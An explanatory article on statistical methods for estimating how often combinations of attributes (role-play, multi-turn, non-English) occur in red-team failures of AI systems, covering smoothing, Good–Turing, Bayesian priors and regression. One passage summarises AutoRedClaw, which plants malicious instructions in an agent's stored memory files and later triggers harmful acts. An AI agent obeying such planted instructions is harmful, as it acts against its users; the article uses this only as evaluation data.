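# Estimating how often failure attributes occur together from sparse red-team data

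## What is a joint failure probability, and why do the data run out?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out where it fails. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The evaluators may work inside or outside the company that built the system, and some red teams consist of AI models that write attacks automatically. An attempt is one try at making the system do something it should not do, such as explaining how to commit a crime or leaking a password. If the system does it, the system has failed, although much of the literature is written from the attacker's point of view and calls the same event a success.

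Most teams record more than the outcome of each attempt. They can also record the language, the number of turns in the conversation, the type of harm the attacker was after, and the framing, such as a plain request or a role-play in which the model speaks as a fictional character. These properties are called attributes. A combination is a set of values for several attributes at once, such as role-play over several turns in Spanish. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), for example, is a dataset of 461,640 submissions from a public challenge in which teams tried to smuggle instructions to an AI system through emails. Each submission is recorded with its text, the level of the challenge, the team, the time and any objectives the attack achieved.

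Evaluators care about combinations because attributes can reinforce each other. A safeguard that handles English role-play and plain requests in Korean may still fail on Korean role-play, and evaluators can't learn this from figures for each attribute separately. But most combinations appear rarely or never in the data. Estimating how often they occur in failures therefore requires an assumption about how the attributes relate, and the choice of assumption can change the estimate severalfold.

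### Three probabilities with the same numerator

Write F for a failure and a for a combination. Three different quantities answer to the loose question "how often does this combination fail?"

- The joint failure probability, P(a, F), is the probability that an attempt has the combination and also fails.
- The failure rate of the combination, P(F | a), is the probability of failure among attempts that have the combination.
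- The share among failures, P(a | F), is the proportion of failures that have the combination.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of them with role-play, and the model fails 50 times, 20 of those under role-play. The joint failure probability of role-play is those 20 failures divided by all attempts, 20/1,000 or 2%. Its failure rate is the 20 failures divided by the role-play attempts, 20/200 or 10%. Its share among failures is the 20 divided by all failures, 20/50 or 40%.

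Two ways of splitting the joint probability link the three:

P(a, F) = P(F | a) × P(a) = P(a | F) × P(F)

Dividing by P(a) gives Bayes' rule:

P(F | a) = P(a | F) × P(F) / P(a)

With the numbers above, 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.10, the 10% that came from counting directly.

The formula also shows what data a team has to keep. To compute the share among failures, a team needs only a record of the failures. The joint failure probability also requires the total number of attempts, but not the attributes of attempts that produced no failure. The failure rate requires those attributes too, because P(a) is a proportion of all attempts, so an archive that holds only successful attacks cannot yield a failure rate, however large it grows.

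Role-play accounts for 40% of the failures in the example, but that doesn't by itself show that role-play is dangerous, because the share also depends on how often the team used it. Suppose the team had used role-play in 800 of its 1,000 attempts instead of 200, with the same 50 failures and the same 20 under role-play. Role-play would then have a failure rate of 2.5%, against 15% for everything else, and an attacker would do better to avoid it.

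The shares also change when the mix of attempts changes, even if the model stays the same. In the original figures, role-play fails at 10% and other attempts at 3.75%. If the team doubles its role-play attempts to 400 out of 1,000, the expected number of failures rises to 62.5, of which 40, or 64%, involve role-play. More generally, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge marks as successful, as an estimate of a probability that is well defined only for a stated distribution of attacks. In practice, the red team's instructions help set that distribution. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and they call coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery".

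The measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats with AI agents and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of chats. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the submissions are a selected set, and the chats that nobody submitted were never judged. In *LLMail-Inject*, some participants sent prompts only to observe the defences, so not every row in the data is an attack.

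A similar ambiguity arises when evaluators sample several responses to one prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would encounter.

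### Three attributes that nobody coded together

We use one invented example from here on. A developer has pooled the failures from several red-team campaigns and looks at three yes/no attributes: whether the attempt used role-play, whether it ran over more than one turn, and whether it was in a language other than English. No campaign recorded all three. Some recorded role-play and turns, others role-play and language, and others turns and language. The developer therefore knows how often each pair of attributes occurs in failures but not how often all three occur together. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all the campaigns sampled the same population of failures.

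| Combination | Share among failures | Product of the single shares |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40% | |
| Multi-turn | 30% | |
| Non-English | 20% | |
| Role-play and multi-turn | 20% | 12% |
| Non-English and role-play | 14% | 8% |
| Non-English and multi-turn | 8% | 6% |
| All three | unknown | 2.4% |

The right-hand column is the independence estimate, which multiplies the single-attribute shares as if the attributes were unrelated. For all three together, it is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.024, or 2.4%. This is the simplest estimate, but the table gives reason to distrust it, because all three pairs occur together more often than independence predicts. Role-play and multi-turn occur together two thirds more often.

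The pair shares limit what the triple share can be. Non-English attempts make up 20% of failures. Attempts that are non-English and involve role-play make up 14%, and attempts that are non-English and multi-turn make up 8%. Those two shares sum to 22%, 2 points more than the non-English total, so at least 2% of failures must have all three attributes. The triple share also cannot exceed the share of the rarest pair, which is 8%. Any value from 2% to 8% fits all the data the developer has. In a pool of 500 failures, that is 10 to 40 failures. The independence estimate of 12 is close to the bottom of this range, while a tree model, which links the attributes through their pair shares, gives 35 (7%).

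A pair share can be high even if the model has no particular weakness to that combination. Role-play often takes a few messages to set up, so red-teamers may write many attempts that are both role-play and multi-turn, and the pair would then be overrepresented among failures because it is overrepresented among attempts. We can't tell which explanation is right from the example's figures, because they are all shares among failures and we would also need the attributes of the attempts that did not fail.

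### How fast the cells multiply

With only three attributes, the right way to close the developer's gap is to have someone code all three on the same failures and count how often they occur together. This gives a direct estimate, which uses only the combination's own data. The method quickly stops working as the number of attributes grows.

A full table of counts has one cell for every combination of attributes. Three yes/no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, and each further attribute doubles the number, so ten give 2^10 = 1,024. The shares in the cells must add up to 1, so any 1,023 of them determine the last, and a description of the table that assumes nothing has 1,023 free parameters. The independence estimate needs only ten, one for each attribute. Adding one for each of the 45 pairs brings the total to just 55, which is much of the appeal of methods based on pairs.

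Suppose the team has 1,000 failures, all coded on ten attributes, and they fall into the cells evenly and at random. The chance that a given cell stays empty is (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 38%, so some 385 combinations would have no failures, and most of the rest would have one or two. Real failures are spread far less evenly. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, point out that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, although the practitioners they interviewed also described risks from multilingual and multi-turn exchanges. In data like that, the non-English half of the table has few failures to spread across its cells.

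The data run out sooner when attributes have more than two values. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that generates attacks on AI agents that keep memory and configuration files from one task to the next. The paper sorts the attacks into 9 risk categories and 12 attack strategies, which makes 108 pairings. It also separates two stages. In the "inject" stage, the attack plants a malicious instruction in the agent's stored files, and in the "trigger" stage, an instruction already in the files leads to a harmful act. A pairing counted as covered after a single success. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system had covered more than 95 pairings in the trigger stage and more than 65 in the inject stage, so up to 12 trigger pairings and up to 42 inject pairings still had no success.

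This is close to a best case, because the system tracks what it has covered and steers new attacks toward the gaps. Li and colleagues observe that a generator without such guidance tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings. The 108 pairings also cover only two attributes. Li and colleagues cross these with the two stages and five kinds of stored file, which gives 1,080 cells, so 500 successes must leave at least 580 empty. The 330-case benchmark they drew from the output covers 100 of the 108 pairings, with an average of about three cases each. That is enough to show that a pairing can work, but far too few to estimate its success rate.

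### What zero failures prove

An empty cell in a table of failures can mean either that the team tried the combination and the model did not fail, or that the team never tried it. If the team never tried it, the data provide no information about the failure rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. A record of n attempts with no failures does provide some information about the rate, and we can calculate how much.

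Suppose the combination has a true failure rate of p and the attempts are independent. Each attempt passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight attempts, 0.05^(1/8) is about 0.69, so the bound is 31%. Eight clean attempts are thus compatible with a model that fails 30% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, a red team would see eight clean attempts 43% of the time. If the true rate were above 31%, the chance of eight clean attempts would be less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 31%, which would require a prior belief about the rate.

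For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n) and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical literature, where the same question arises about side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. At n = 100, the rule gives 3% and the exact formula gives 2.95%. At n = 8, the rule gives 37.5%, which is too high, so small cells need the exact formula.

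Failures can be too rare for a small sample to detect. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a probability of about one in a million per response, which evaluators will almost certainly miss if they sample ten responses to a prompt. After ten safe responses, the upper bound on that probability is 26%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists missed vulnerabilities among the known shortcomings of red-teaming, and Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low.

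Kaur turns the calculation around and asks how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs. Take two hypotheses: the harm rate is at an elevated level p_u, or it is at a lower, acceptable level p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the odds after the test, so a ratio near 1 means the test barely changes them. For 520 clean prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and rates of 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A 50% belief in the elevated rate would fall to 44%. With rates of 1% against 0.5%, the same number of clean prompts gives a ratio of 0.07, and the belief falls to about 7%. Kaur concludes that clean benchmarks are good evidence about common harms and almost no evidence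 about rare ones, which seems right.

Kaur also asks how many prompts a team needs so that a model with a given harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses. The number comes from solving the earlier upper-bound equation for n instead of p. A harm rate of 1% requires 299 prompts, and a rate of 0.1% requires roughly ten times as many. The table below applies these formulas to a 1% rate, with 0.5% as the acceptable alternative.

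| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio, 1% against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% | 0.96 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 0.60 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 0.07 |

Most cells of a red-team table that hold any attempts fall in the top rows. In cells that small, one failure usually carries more information than a clean record. Kaur derives the harm rate at which the two are equally informative, again comparing a given rate with half that rate. For 520 prompts, it is 0.13%. The same reasoning puts it near 9% for eight attempts, so if the rate in question is no higher than that, a single failure among the eight should change beliefs more than eight passes would.

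All of this assumes approximately independent trials, and Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert who adjusts each one to the previous reply as a single trial. The inputs to the formula are often missing too. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials for a yes/no harm rate.

Even if a team kept perfect records and ran only independent attempts, it would need 299 clean attempts per cell to bring the upper bound down to 1% in each of the 1,024 cells that ten yes/no attributes create, or 306,176 attempts in total. That is more than all the chats in the public competition with 464 participants, and it would cover only ten attributes of one model. With so many attempts needed, any estimate for most of the cells has to draw on attempts outside them.

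## What can smoothing do for combinations with few or no failures?

Smoothing moves raw counts toward a chosen baseline, so that a combination with no recorded failures does not get a probability of zero. The baseline can be crude, such as an equal share for every combination, or come from a simple model of the attributes. The choice matters a lot in a sparse table, because most of the estimate comes from the baseline rather than the data.

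### Adding the same amount to every cell

Suppose a table has K cells and n failures, n_c of them in cell c. Additive smoothing adds a constant α to every count and estimates the cell's share among failures as

(n_c + α) / (n + Kα)

The denominator grows by Kα so that the shares still add up to 1. For example, ten yes/no attributes make 1,024 cells. With 100 failures and α = 1, a combination that never appeared gets a share of 1/1,124, or 0.09%, and one that appeared once gets 2/1,124, or 0.18%, down from a raw share of 1%.

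The same formula comes out of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible answer is before the data arrive, and updates it to a posterior distribution. The usual prior for a table of shares is the Dirichlet distribution. If its parameter is α for every cell, the mean of the posterior is exactly the smoothed share above. Agresti and Hitchcock (2005), in *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis*, a survey of the field, write this mean as a weighted average of the raw share and the prior share:

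[n / (n + Kα)] × (n_c / n) + [Kα / (n + Kα)] × (1 / K)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding Kα imaginary failures, spread evenly over the table. In the example, that is 1,024 imaginary failures against 100 real ones, so the prior gets 91% of the weight in the estimates.

A smaller α gives the data more weight. Agresti and Hitchcock trace α = 1 to De Morgan in 1847. Harold Jeffreys's rule gives 0.5, and Perks suggested 1/K in 1947. For 100 failures and 1,024 cells, these choices give the following results.

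| α | Share of an unseen combination | Share of a combination seen once | Weight of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw shares) | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.001% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.54% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.25% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.18% | 91% |

Setting α to 1 makes every possible table equally plausible in advance, which is a strong assumption when there are 1,024 cells. Half of the cells are non-English, so before any failures are observed, this prior puts a 95% probability on a non-English share between 47% and 53%. If 20 of the 100 failures turn out to be non-English, adding up the smoothed cells gives a share of (20 + 512)/1,124, or 47%. Smoothing has replaced a reasonably good raw estimate of 20% with a much worse one.

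Agresti and Hitchcock observe that smoothed shares are slightly biased but usually have a smaller total squared error than raw shares. Fienberg and Holland (1972), in *On the choice of flattening constants for estimating multinomial probabilities*, interpret each α by the largest number of small cell probabilities a table can have before smoothing stops beating the raw shares. A red-team table may have hundreds of such cells. Suppose that all failures fall into just 20 of the 1,024 combinations, with equal probability. With 100 failures, the expected total squared error is 0.0095 for the raw shares and 0.041 with α = 1, more than four times as large, because the formula assigns most of the probability to combinations that never fail. Some cells may be impossible, such as a single-turn attempt that escalates over several turns, and for those a raw share of zero is correct.

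### A prior centred on independence

The even baseline is a poor guess, because single-attribute shares already show that some values are more common than others. A better baseline is the independence estimate, p_c, which multiplies those shares. If the prior counts as M imaginary failures distributed in proportion to p_c, the estimate becomes

(n_c + M p_c) / (n + M)

In 1956, I. J. Good estimated "association factors", each of which is a cell's probability divided by its probability under independence. In the developer's pool of failures, the association factor of role-play and multi-turn is 20% divided by 12%, or 1.67. Fienberg and Holland later used the independence fit as the centre of a Dirichlet prior. The resulting estimator leaves single-attribute shares at their observed values, provided that p_c comes from the same data, so it avoids distorting the non-English share. R Documentation's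 *Pseudo-Bayes estimates of cell probabilities* describes a function that computes this estimator, with an option to set M manually.

Suppose the developer from the running example has someone code 20 failures on all three attributes, and none is role-play, multi-turn and non-English at once. The independence estimate for that combination is 2.4%. With M = 20, the smoothed estimate is (0 + 20 × 0.024)/(20 + 20), or 1.2%.

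That is below the 2% minimum that the developer's pair shares imply, because the formula doesn't use the pair data. A prior centred on the tree model's 7% would instead give 3.5%, which is at least within the possible range.

The developer also has to choose M. Fienberg and Holland showed which value minimises the expected total squared error, if the true shares are π_c:

M = (1 − Σ π_c²) / Σ (p_c − π_c)²

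The denominator measures how far the baseline is from the truth, so a baseline close to the truth gets a large weight. The true shares are unknown, so Fienberg and Holland substitute the raw ones. Suppose 10 of the developer's 20 failures have none of the three attributes, 4 are role-play and multi-turn, 3 are role-play and non-English, 1 is multi-turn and non-English, 1 is role-play only and 1 is multi-turn only. The formula then gives M of about 7, and the estimate for the triple drops to 0.6%. The attributes are not independent, so the formula correctly gives the independence baseline less weight. But for an empty cell, less weight on the baseline moves the estimate closer to zero. The rule minimises the total error across the table, which can make the estimate worse for the one cell the developer cares about.

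In 1967, Good proposed another way to estimate the weight from the data. He argued that none of the standard constants was appropriate and put a prior on the constant itself. Albert (2010) describes this approach in *Good Smoothing* and applies it to tables of two groups with 20 trials each. If one group succeeds every time and the other never does, the estimated weight of the baseline, which assumes equal success rates, is 0.3 observations. If each group succeeds 10 times, the estimated weight is 4 observations.

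In Albert's example with real data, two supervisors each rated the same 72 student teachers as authoritarian, democratic or permissive. No teacher was rated democratic by the first supervisor and permissive by the second, but if the ratings were independent, we would expect about five. Albert's estimate for this empty cell is 1.3, because the ratings are clearly dependent and the method moves the counts only modestly toward independence. That seems a reasonable compromise for nine cells and 72 observations, but red-team tables rarely have so many observations per cell.

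### How much probability lies in combinations nobody has seen?

Good also had a more basic objection to adding a constant. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953), he pointed out that such estimates ignore information in the full set of counts. If many combinations have appeared exactly once, there are probably more that the team hasn't seen yet. If every combination in the data has appeared ten times, the team has probably found most of the combinations its method can find.

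The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. Write n_1 for the number of combinations that appear exactly once. The probability that the next failure has a combination not yet in the data is approximately

n_1 / n

We can see why by removing one of the n failures at random and treating it as the next one. None of the other failures has its combination if and only if that combination appeared exactly once, and the chance of this is n_1/n. Good credited the formula to Turing, who had given him an intuitive demonstration. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Good later forgot the details and Turing's own argument is lost.

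Suppose the 100 failures fall into 60 combinations. Forty appear once, ten appear twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 40 failures. The Good–Turing estimate is 40/100, so the next failure has about a 40% chance of showing an unrecorded combination. Additive smoothing would put that chance at 964/1,124, or 86%, with α = 1, and at less than 1% with α = 1/1,024. It matches the Good–Turing estimate when α is about 0.07.

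Good's formula also gives combinations seen r times a total probability of about (r + 1) × n_(r+1) / n, where n_(r+1) is the number of combinations seen r + 1 times. The 40 combinations seen once therefore share 2 × 10/100, or 20%, which is 0.5% each instead of the raw 1%. Together, the unseen combinations and those seen once would make up about 60% of future failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a similar idea to deployed machine-learning systems, and measures the total probability of situations with less than a minimum amount of data, including those with none.

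*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) cites a proof by Orlitsky and Suresh that the estimator always performs nearly as well as an idealised one that has prior information about the true probabilities. With only 100 failures, however, the guarantees on the unseen total are weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a bound by McAllester and Ortiz under which the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n) with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, this is 52 percentage points for 100 failures, so the true value behind the 40% estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 92%. For 10,000 failures, it is 5 points. The bound holds for every possible distribution, and the typical error is smaller, but with 100 failures, estimates of 35% and 45% are still weak evidence of a real difference.

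The estimate also depends on how finely the team codes its data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses n_1/n to estimate how many new items further sampling would find, notes that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the figure. In red-teaming, splitting role-play into thirty types of character would do the same. Copying lowers the estimate, because when red-teamers submit a successful attack five times, a combination that would have appeared once no longer counts toward n_1. The formula assumes independent draws, and its estimate applies to the next failure from the same process, not to failures from a new team or from ordinary users.

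Good–Turing does not show which unseen combinations are likely, because it treats all combinations with the same count alike. The 40% in the example averages 0.04% across the 964 empty cells, but nearly all of it could belong to five of them. A team can use the total to decide whether to keep testing, but not to choose what to test.

### From shares to failure rates

Everything so far has concerned shares among failures. If the team also knows how many attempts it made with a combination, it can smooth the failure rate in the same way. The usual prior for a single probability is the beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two cells, one for failures and one for passes. A beta prior with mean m and a weight of M attempts gives, after y failures in n attempts, a posterior mean of

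(y + Mm) / (n + M)

A uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, has m = 0.5 and M = 2. This gives the estimate (y + 1)/(n + 2), which Laplace suggested in 1774. After eight attempts without a failure, the estimate is 1/10, or 10%. The posterior under this prior also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 28%, a kind of statement that an upper confidence bound does not support.

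A uniform prior treats a failure rate of 90% as being as plausible as one of 5%, which few evaluators believe. The empirical Bayes approach uses earlier evaluations to set a better prior. Statisticians traditionally choose the prior that makes the earlier results most probable, but matching the mean and spread of the earlier failure rates is easier to follow. A beta prior with mean m that counts as M attempts has variance m(1 − m)/(M + 1). Suppose that failure rates across earlier combinations average 5% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, after allowing for sampling noise. Solving for M gives about 20, so the prior counts as 20 attempts with one failure. Eight clean attempts then give an estimate of 1/28, or 3.6%, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 10.5%. Two failures in eight attempts give 3/28, or 10.7%, compared with a direct estimate of 25%.

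Agresti and Hitchcock point out that the intervals come out too narrow because the calculation treats the fitted m and M as known. Hierarchical models fix this by giving m and M a prior of their own. The fitted prior also assumes that the new combination resembles the old ones. If the earlier evaluations were mostly plain requests in English, the average of 5% may be a bad starting point for role-play in Korean. A regression can give each combination its own starting point, based on its attributes.

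Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested the beta approach on real evaluation results. They built it for a competition in which a program predicts an AI system's benchmark performance from at most 31 of its results. Their prior has only as much weight as two observations. They set its mean using 17.7 million public responses, including some from the LLMail-Inject challenge. Each of 301 models has its own mean, and the rest use an overall mean of 51%.

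The offline test used 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, and randomly split each pairing's results eight times into results to reveal and results to predict. The prior for each pairing excluded the benchmark's whole family. The test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. The method scored 0.253 with no results revealed, slightly worse than the constant, and 0.174 with 31 revealed. The weighted average over all six stages was 0.200. The team reports a score of 0.188 from a single run in the competition's own online test, 24.6% better than the constant.

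The fitted prior did not improve the average offline score. When Ergun and colleagues replaced it with a mean of 50% in every case, the score was 0.1996, compared with 0.2003 for the fitted prior. A prior with a mean of 50% and a weight of two is the uniform prior, which gives Laplace's rule, so Laplace's rule did about as well as a prior fitted to 17.7 million responses. This is partly because 46 of the 79 pairings had no model-specific mean and used the overall mean, which was close to 50%.

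I would not take this as evidence that priors don't matter in red-teaming. Success rates on the benchmarks averaged near 50%, close to the mean of a uniform prior. Failures in red-teaming are often much rarer. With a prior weight of two and no failures in eight attempts, a prior mean of 50% gives an estimate of 10%, and a prior mean of 5% gives 1%. Ergun and colleagues also predict rates for whole benchmarks, not for combinations of attributes, and they reused the same 79 pairings throughout development. They did not test whether the posterior intervals contain the true rate as often as they should.

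### Does the prior decide the answer?

A sceptic could call smoothed estimates guesswork because they depend on the choice of prior. R. A. Fisher objected to uniform priors in 1956 because a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. The choice of scale matters most near zero. J. B. S. Haldane found it natural to treat a mutation rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 as about as likely as one between one in ten million and one in a million. A uniform prior makes the higher range ten times as likely as the lower one.

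The best reply is that the influence of the prior is easy to calculate, and evaluators can publish it. Ergun and colleagues give the formula: if two priors have the same weight M and means m and m′, the estimates after n observations differ by exactly

[M / (n + M)] × |m − m′|

When the prior has a weight of two, moving its mean from 10% to 90% changes the prediction by 4.8 points after 31 results and by 16 points after eight. The table below shows the same comparison for the developer's triple when it appears in none of 20 fully coded failures and when it appears in 10 of 200.

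| Baseline for the triple | Weight M | Estimate after 0 of 20 | Estimate after 10 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (12.5%), α = 1 | 8 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Equal shares (12.5%), α = 1/8 | 1 | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Independence (2.4%) | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Independence (2.4%) | 20 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Tree model (7%) | 20 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 200 failures, but with 20 it changes the estimate sevenfold, so the sceptic is right in that case. Finding no triples in 20 failures is weak evidence about the true share, because it would happen 19% of the time if that share were 8% and 67% of the time if it were 2%. If the developer starts by treating every value in the possible range of 2% to 8% as equally plausible, the 20 failures lower the estimate only from 5% to 4.4%.

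Observing more failures in other combinations does not help rank the combinations that have none. The estimate for a combination with no failures is M p_c/(n + M), where p_c is its baseline, so the ratio between two such estimates is always the ratio of their baselines. If the prior makes Korean role-play three times as common among failures as Spanish role-play, and neither appears in 1,000 failures, their estimates still differ by a factor of three. Any ranking of unseen combinations has to come from a baseline that uses what the team knows about their attributes.

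## How can estimates borrow information from similar combinations?

A regression can give every combination its own baseline, because it predicts the failure rate from attributes that many combinations share. A team may have made few attempts that combine role-play, several turns and a language other than English, but it will have made many with one or two of those attributes. To estimate a rate, the team needs the attributes of every attempt, including those that didn't produce a failure, but trying long role-plays more often no longer inflates the result.

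Suppose the developer from the running example runs a new campaign of 1,000 attempts and has all three attributes coded for each one.

### One effect per attribute, per pair or per combination

Logistic regression works with the odds of failure, p/(1 − p). A failure rate of 8% means odds of 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. The simplest model has one effect per attribute:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × role-play + β₂ × multi-turn + β₃ × non-English

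Each attribute equals 1 if the attempt has it and 0 if it doesn't. Adding effects on the log scale multiplies the odds. Suppose plain single-turn requests in English fail 1.1% of the time (odds of 1/92), and role-play multiplies the odds by 2.5, multiple turns by 2 and a non-English language by 1.6. All three together multiply the odds by 8, giving odds of 8/92 and a predicted failure rate of 8%. The developer can make this prediction even if no attempt had all three attributes.

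The model assumes that each attribute multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever else is present. Unlike the independence estimate, it doesn't restrict how often the attributes can occur together. If the developer added percentage points instead of multiplying odds, the same three single-attribute rates would predict 4.3% for the triple, about half what the model predicts. A claim that two attributes "don't interact" therefore means little without a stated scale.

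A pairwise interaction lets two attributes reinforce each other, so the odds for non-English role-play might be twice what the separate effects imply. The predicted odds for the triple would then also double, to 16/92, a rate of 14.8%. Some of the evidence for this interaction comes from single-turn attempts, so the prediction depends on the assumption that there is no three-way interaction, meaning that role-play and language reinforce each other equally in short and long conversations.

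With ten attributes, many of the 45 pairs will have few failures. If a pair has attempts but no failures, an ordinary fit pushes its odds factor toward zero and predicts that no combination containing the pair ever fails. Analysts avoid this with a prior or a penalty that pulls the interaction effects toward no interaction unless the data are strong.

A multilevel model adds a random effect, u_c, for each combination, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. This lets a combination's estimate differ from the prediction if its own data support the difference. If τ is 0.5, 95% of combinations have odds within a factor of 2.7 of the prediction, so a combination with a predicted rate of 8% probably has a true rate between 3% and 19%. Data from other combinations show how large these differences usually are, but not whether a given combination is above or below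 its prediction.

| Model | What a sparse combination borrows | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One effect per attribute | Failure rates of all attempts that share an attribute | Each attribute multiplies the odds by a constant factor |
| Pairwise interactions | Also the failure rates of attempts that share a pair | A third attribute does not change how a pair interacts |
| Random effect per combination | Also the typical size of departures from the prediction | Nothing known in advance shows which combinations depart upward |

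### How much weight should the regression get?

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot worked out a simple version of this compromise in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Their model uses rates instead of log-odds, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

Let z be the direct estimate for a combination and d its sampling variance. Let m be the regression's prediction, and suppose that true rates vary around such predictions with variance σ². The combined estimate is wz + (1 − w)m, and we want the best weight w. If the sampling error and the regression's error are independent and average zero, the expected squared error is

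w²d + (1 − w)²σ²

This is smallest when wd = (1 − w)σ², which gives

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

The direct estimate gets less weight when it is noisy (large d) and more weight when the regression is unreliable (large σ²). If both kinds of error are normally distributed, the same formula gives the Bayesian posterior mean.

Suppose ten of the developer's attempts had all three attributes and two of them failed. The direct estimate is 20%, with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016. The regression predicts 8%, and σ is 5 percentage points, so σ² is 0.0025. The weight on the direct estimate is 0.0025/0.0185 = 0.135, and the combined estimate is

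0.135 × 20% + 0.865 × 8% = 9.6%

The developer multiplies this by the combination's share of attempts, 10/1,000, to get a joint failure probability of about 0.1%. That is half of the 0.2% obtained by counting failures directly.

Ten attempts move the estimate only 1.6 points from the regression's prediction and reduce the standard deviation only slightly, from 5 points to about 4.6. With 20 failures in 100 attempts, the weight rises to 0.61 and the estimate to 15.3%. With no attempts, the estimate is the regression's 8%.

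σ also has to be estimated from the data. The gaps between direct estimates and predictions contain both sampling noise and real departures from the regression, so σ² can be estimated by subtracting the average sampling variance from the average squared gap. If the squared gaps average 0.0185 across combinations and the sampling variances average 0.016, the difference is 0.0025, which is the σ² in the example. When the difference is negative, the usual rule is to set σ² to zero, and every combination gets the regression's prediction regardless of its own data. With only a handful of combinations, the difference can easily be negative by chance.

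### Tests of borrowing in 2024

Three papers from 2024 tested how well estimators of this kind measure the performance of AI systems in small subgroups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied how to audit systems for fairness across combinations of race, age and gender. Their main dataset held 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, and the model they evaluated on it predicted who would return within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 admissions and divided them into 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

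Their regression includes an indicator for each attribute value, an indicator for each of the 32 combinations, and seven other features, such as the number of earlier hospital stays. They fitted it with the lasso, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

Σ (prediction − z)² / d + λ × Σ |coefficient|

The first sum runs over subgroups and the second over features. If λ is zero, the combination indicators can match every direct estimate exactly. If λ is very large, every subgroup gets the same average. Herlihy's team chose a value in between by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest.

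Across 20 samples and six performance measures, the method was considerably more accurate than direct estimates, with the largest gain in subgroups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and contained the true value about as often as they should. But two older methods that shrink every subgroup toward a common average did about as well, which suggests that the attribute effects added little information beyond that average in these data.

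In a second test, Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers. When they treated the snippets as independent, statistical tests supported an interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged the errors for each speaker, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, but the separate effects of race and gender remained. A red team that counts fifty rewrites of one prompt as fifty independent attempts could find a spurious interaction between role-play and language in the same way.

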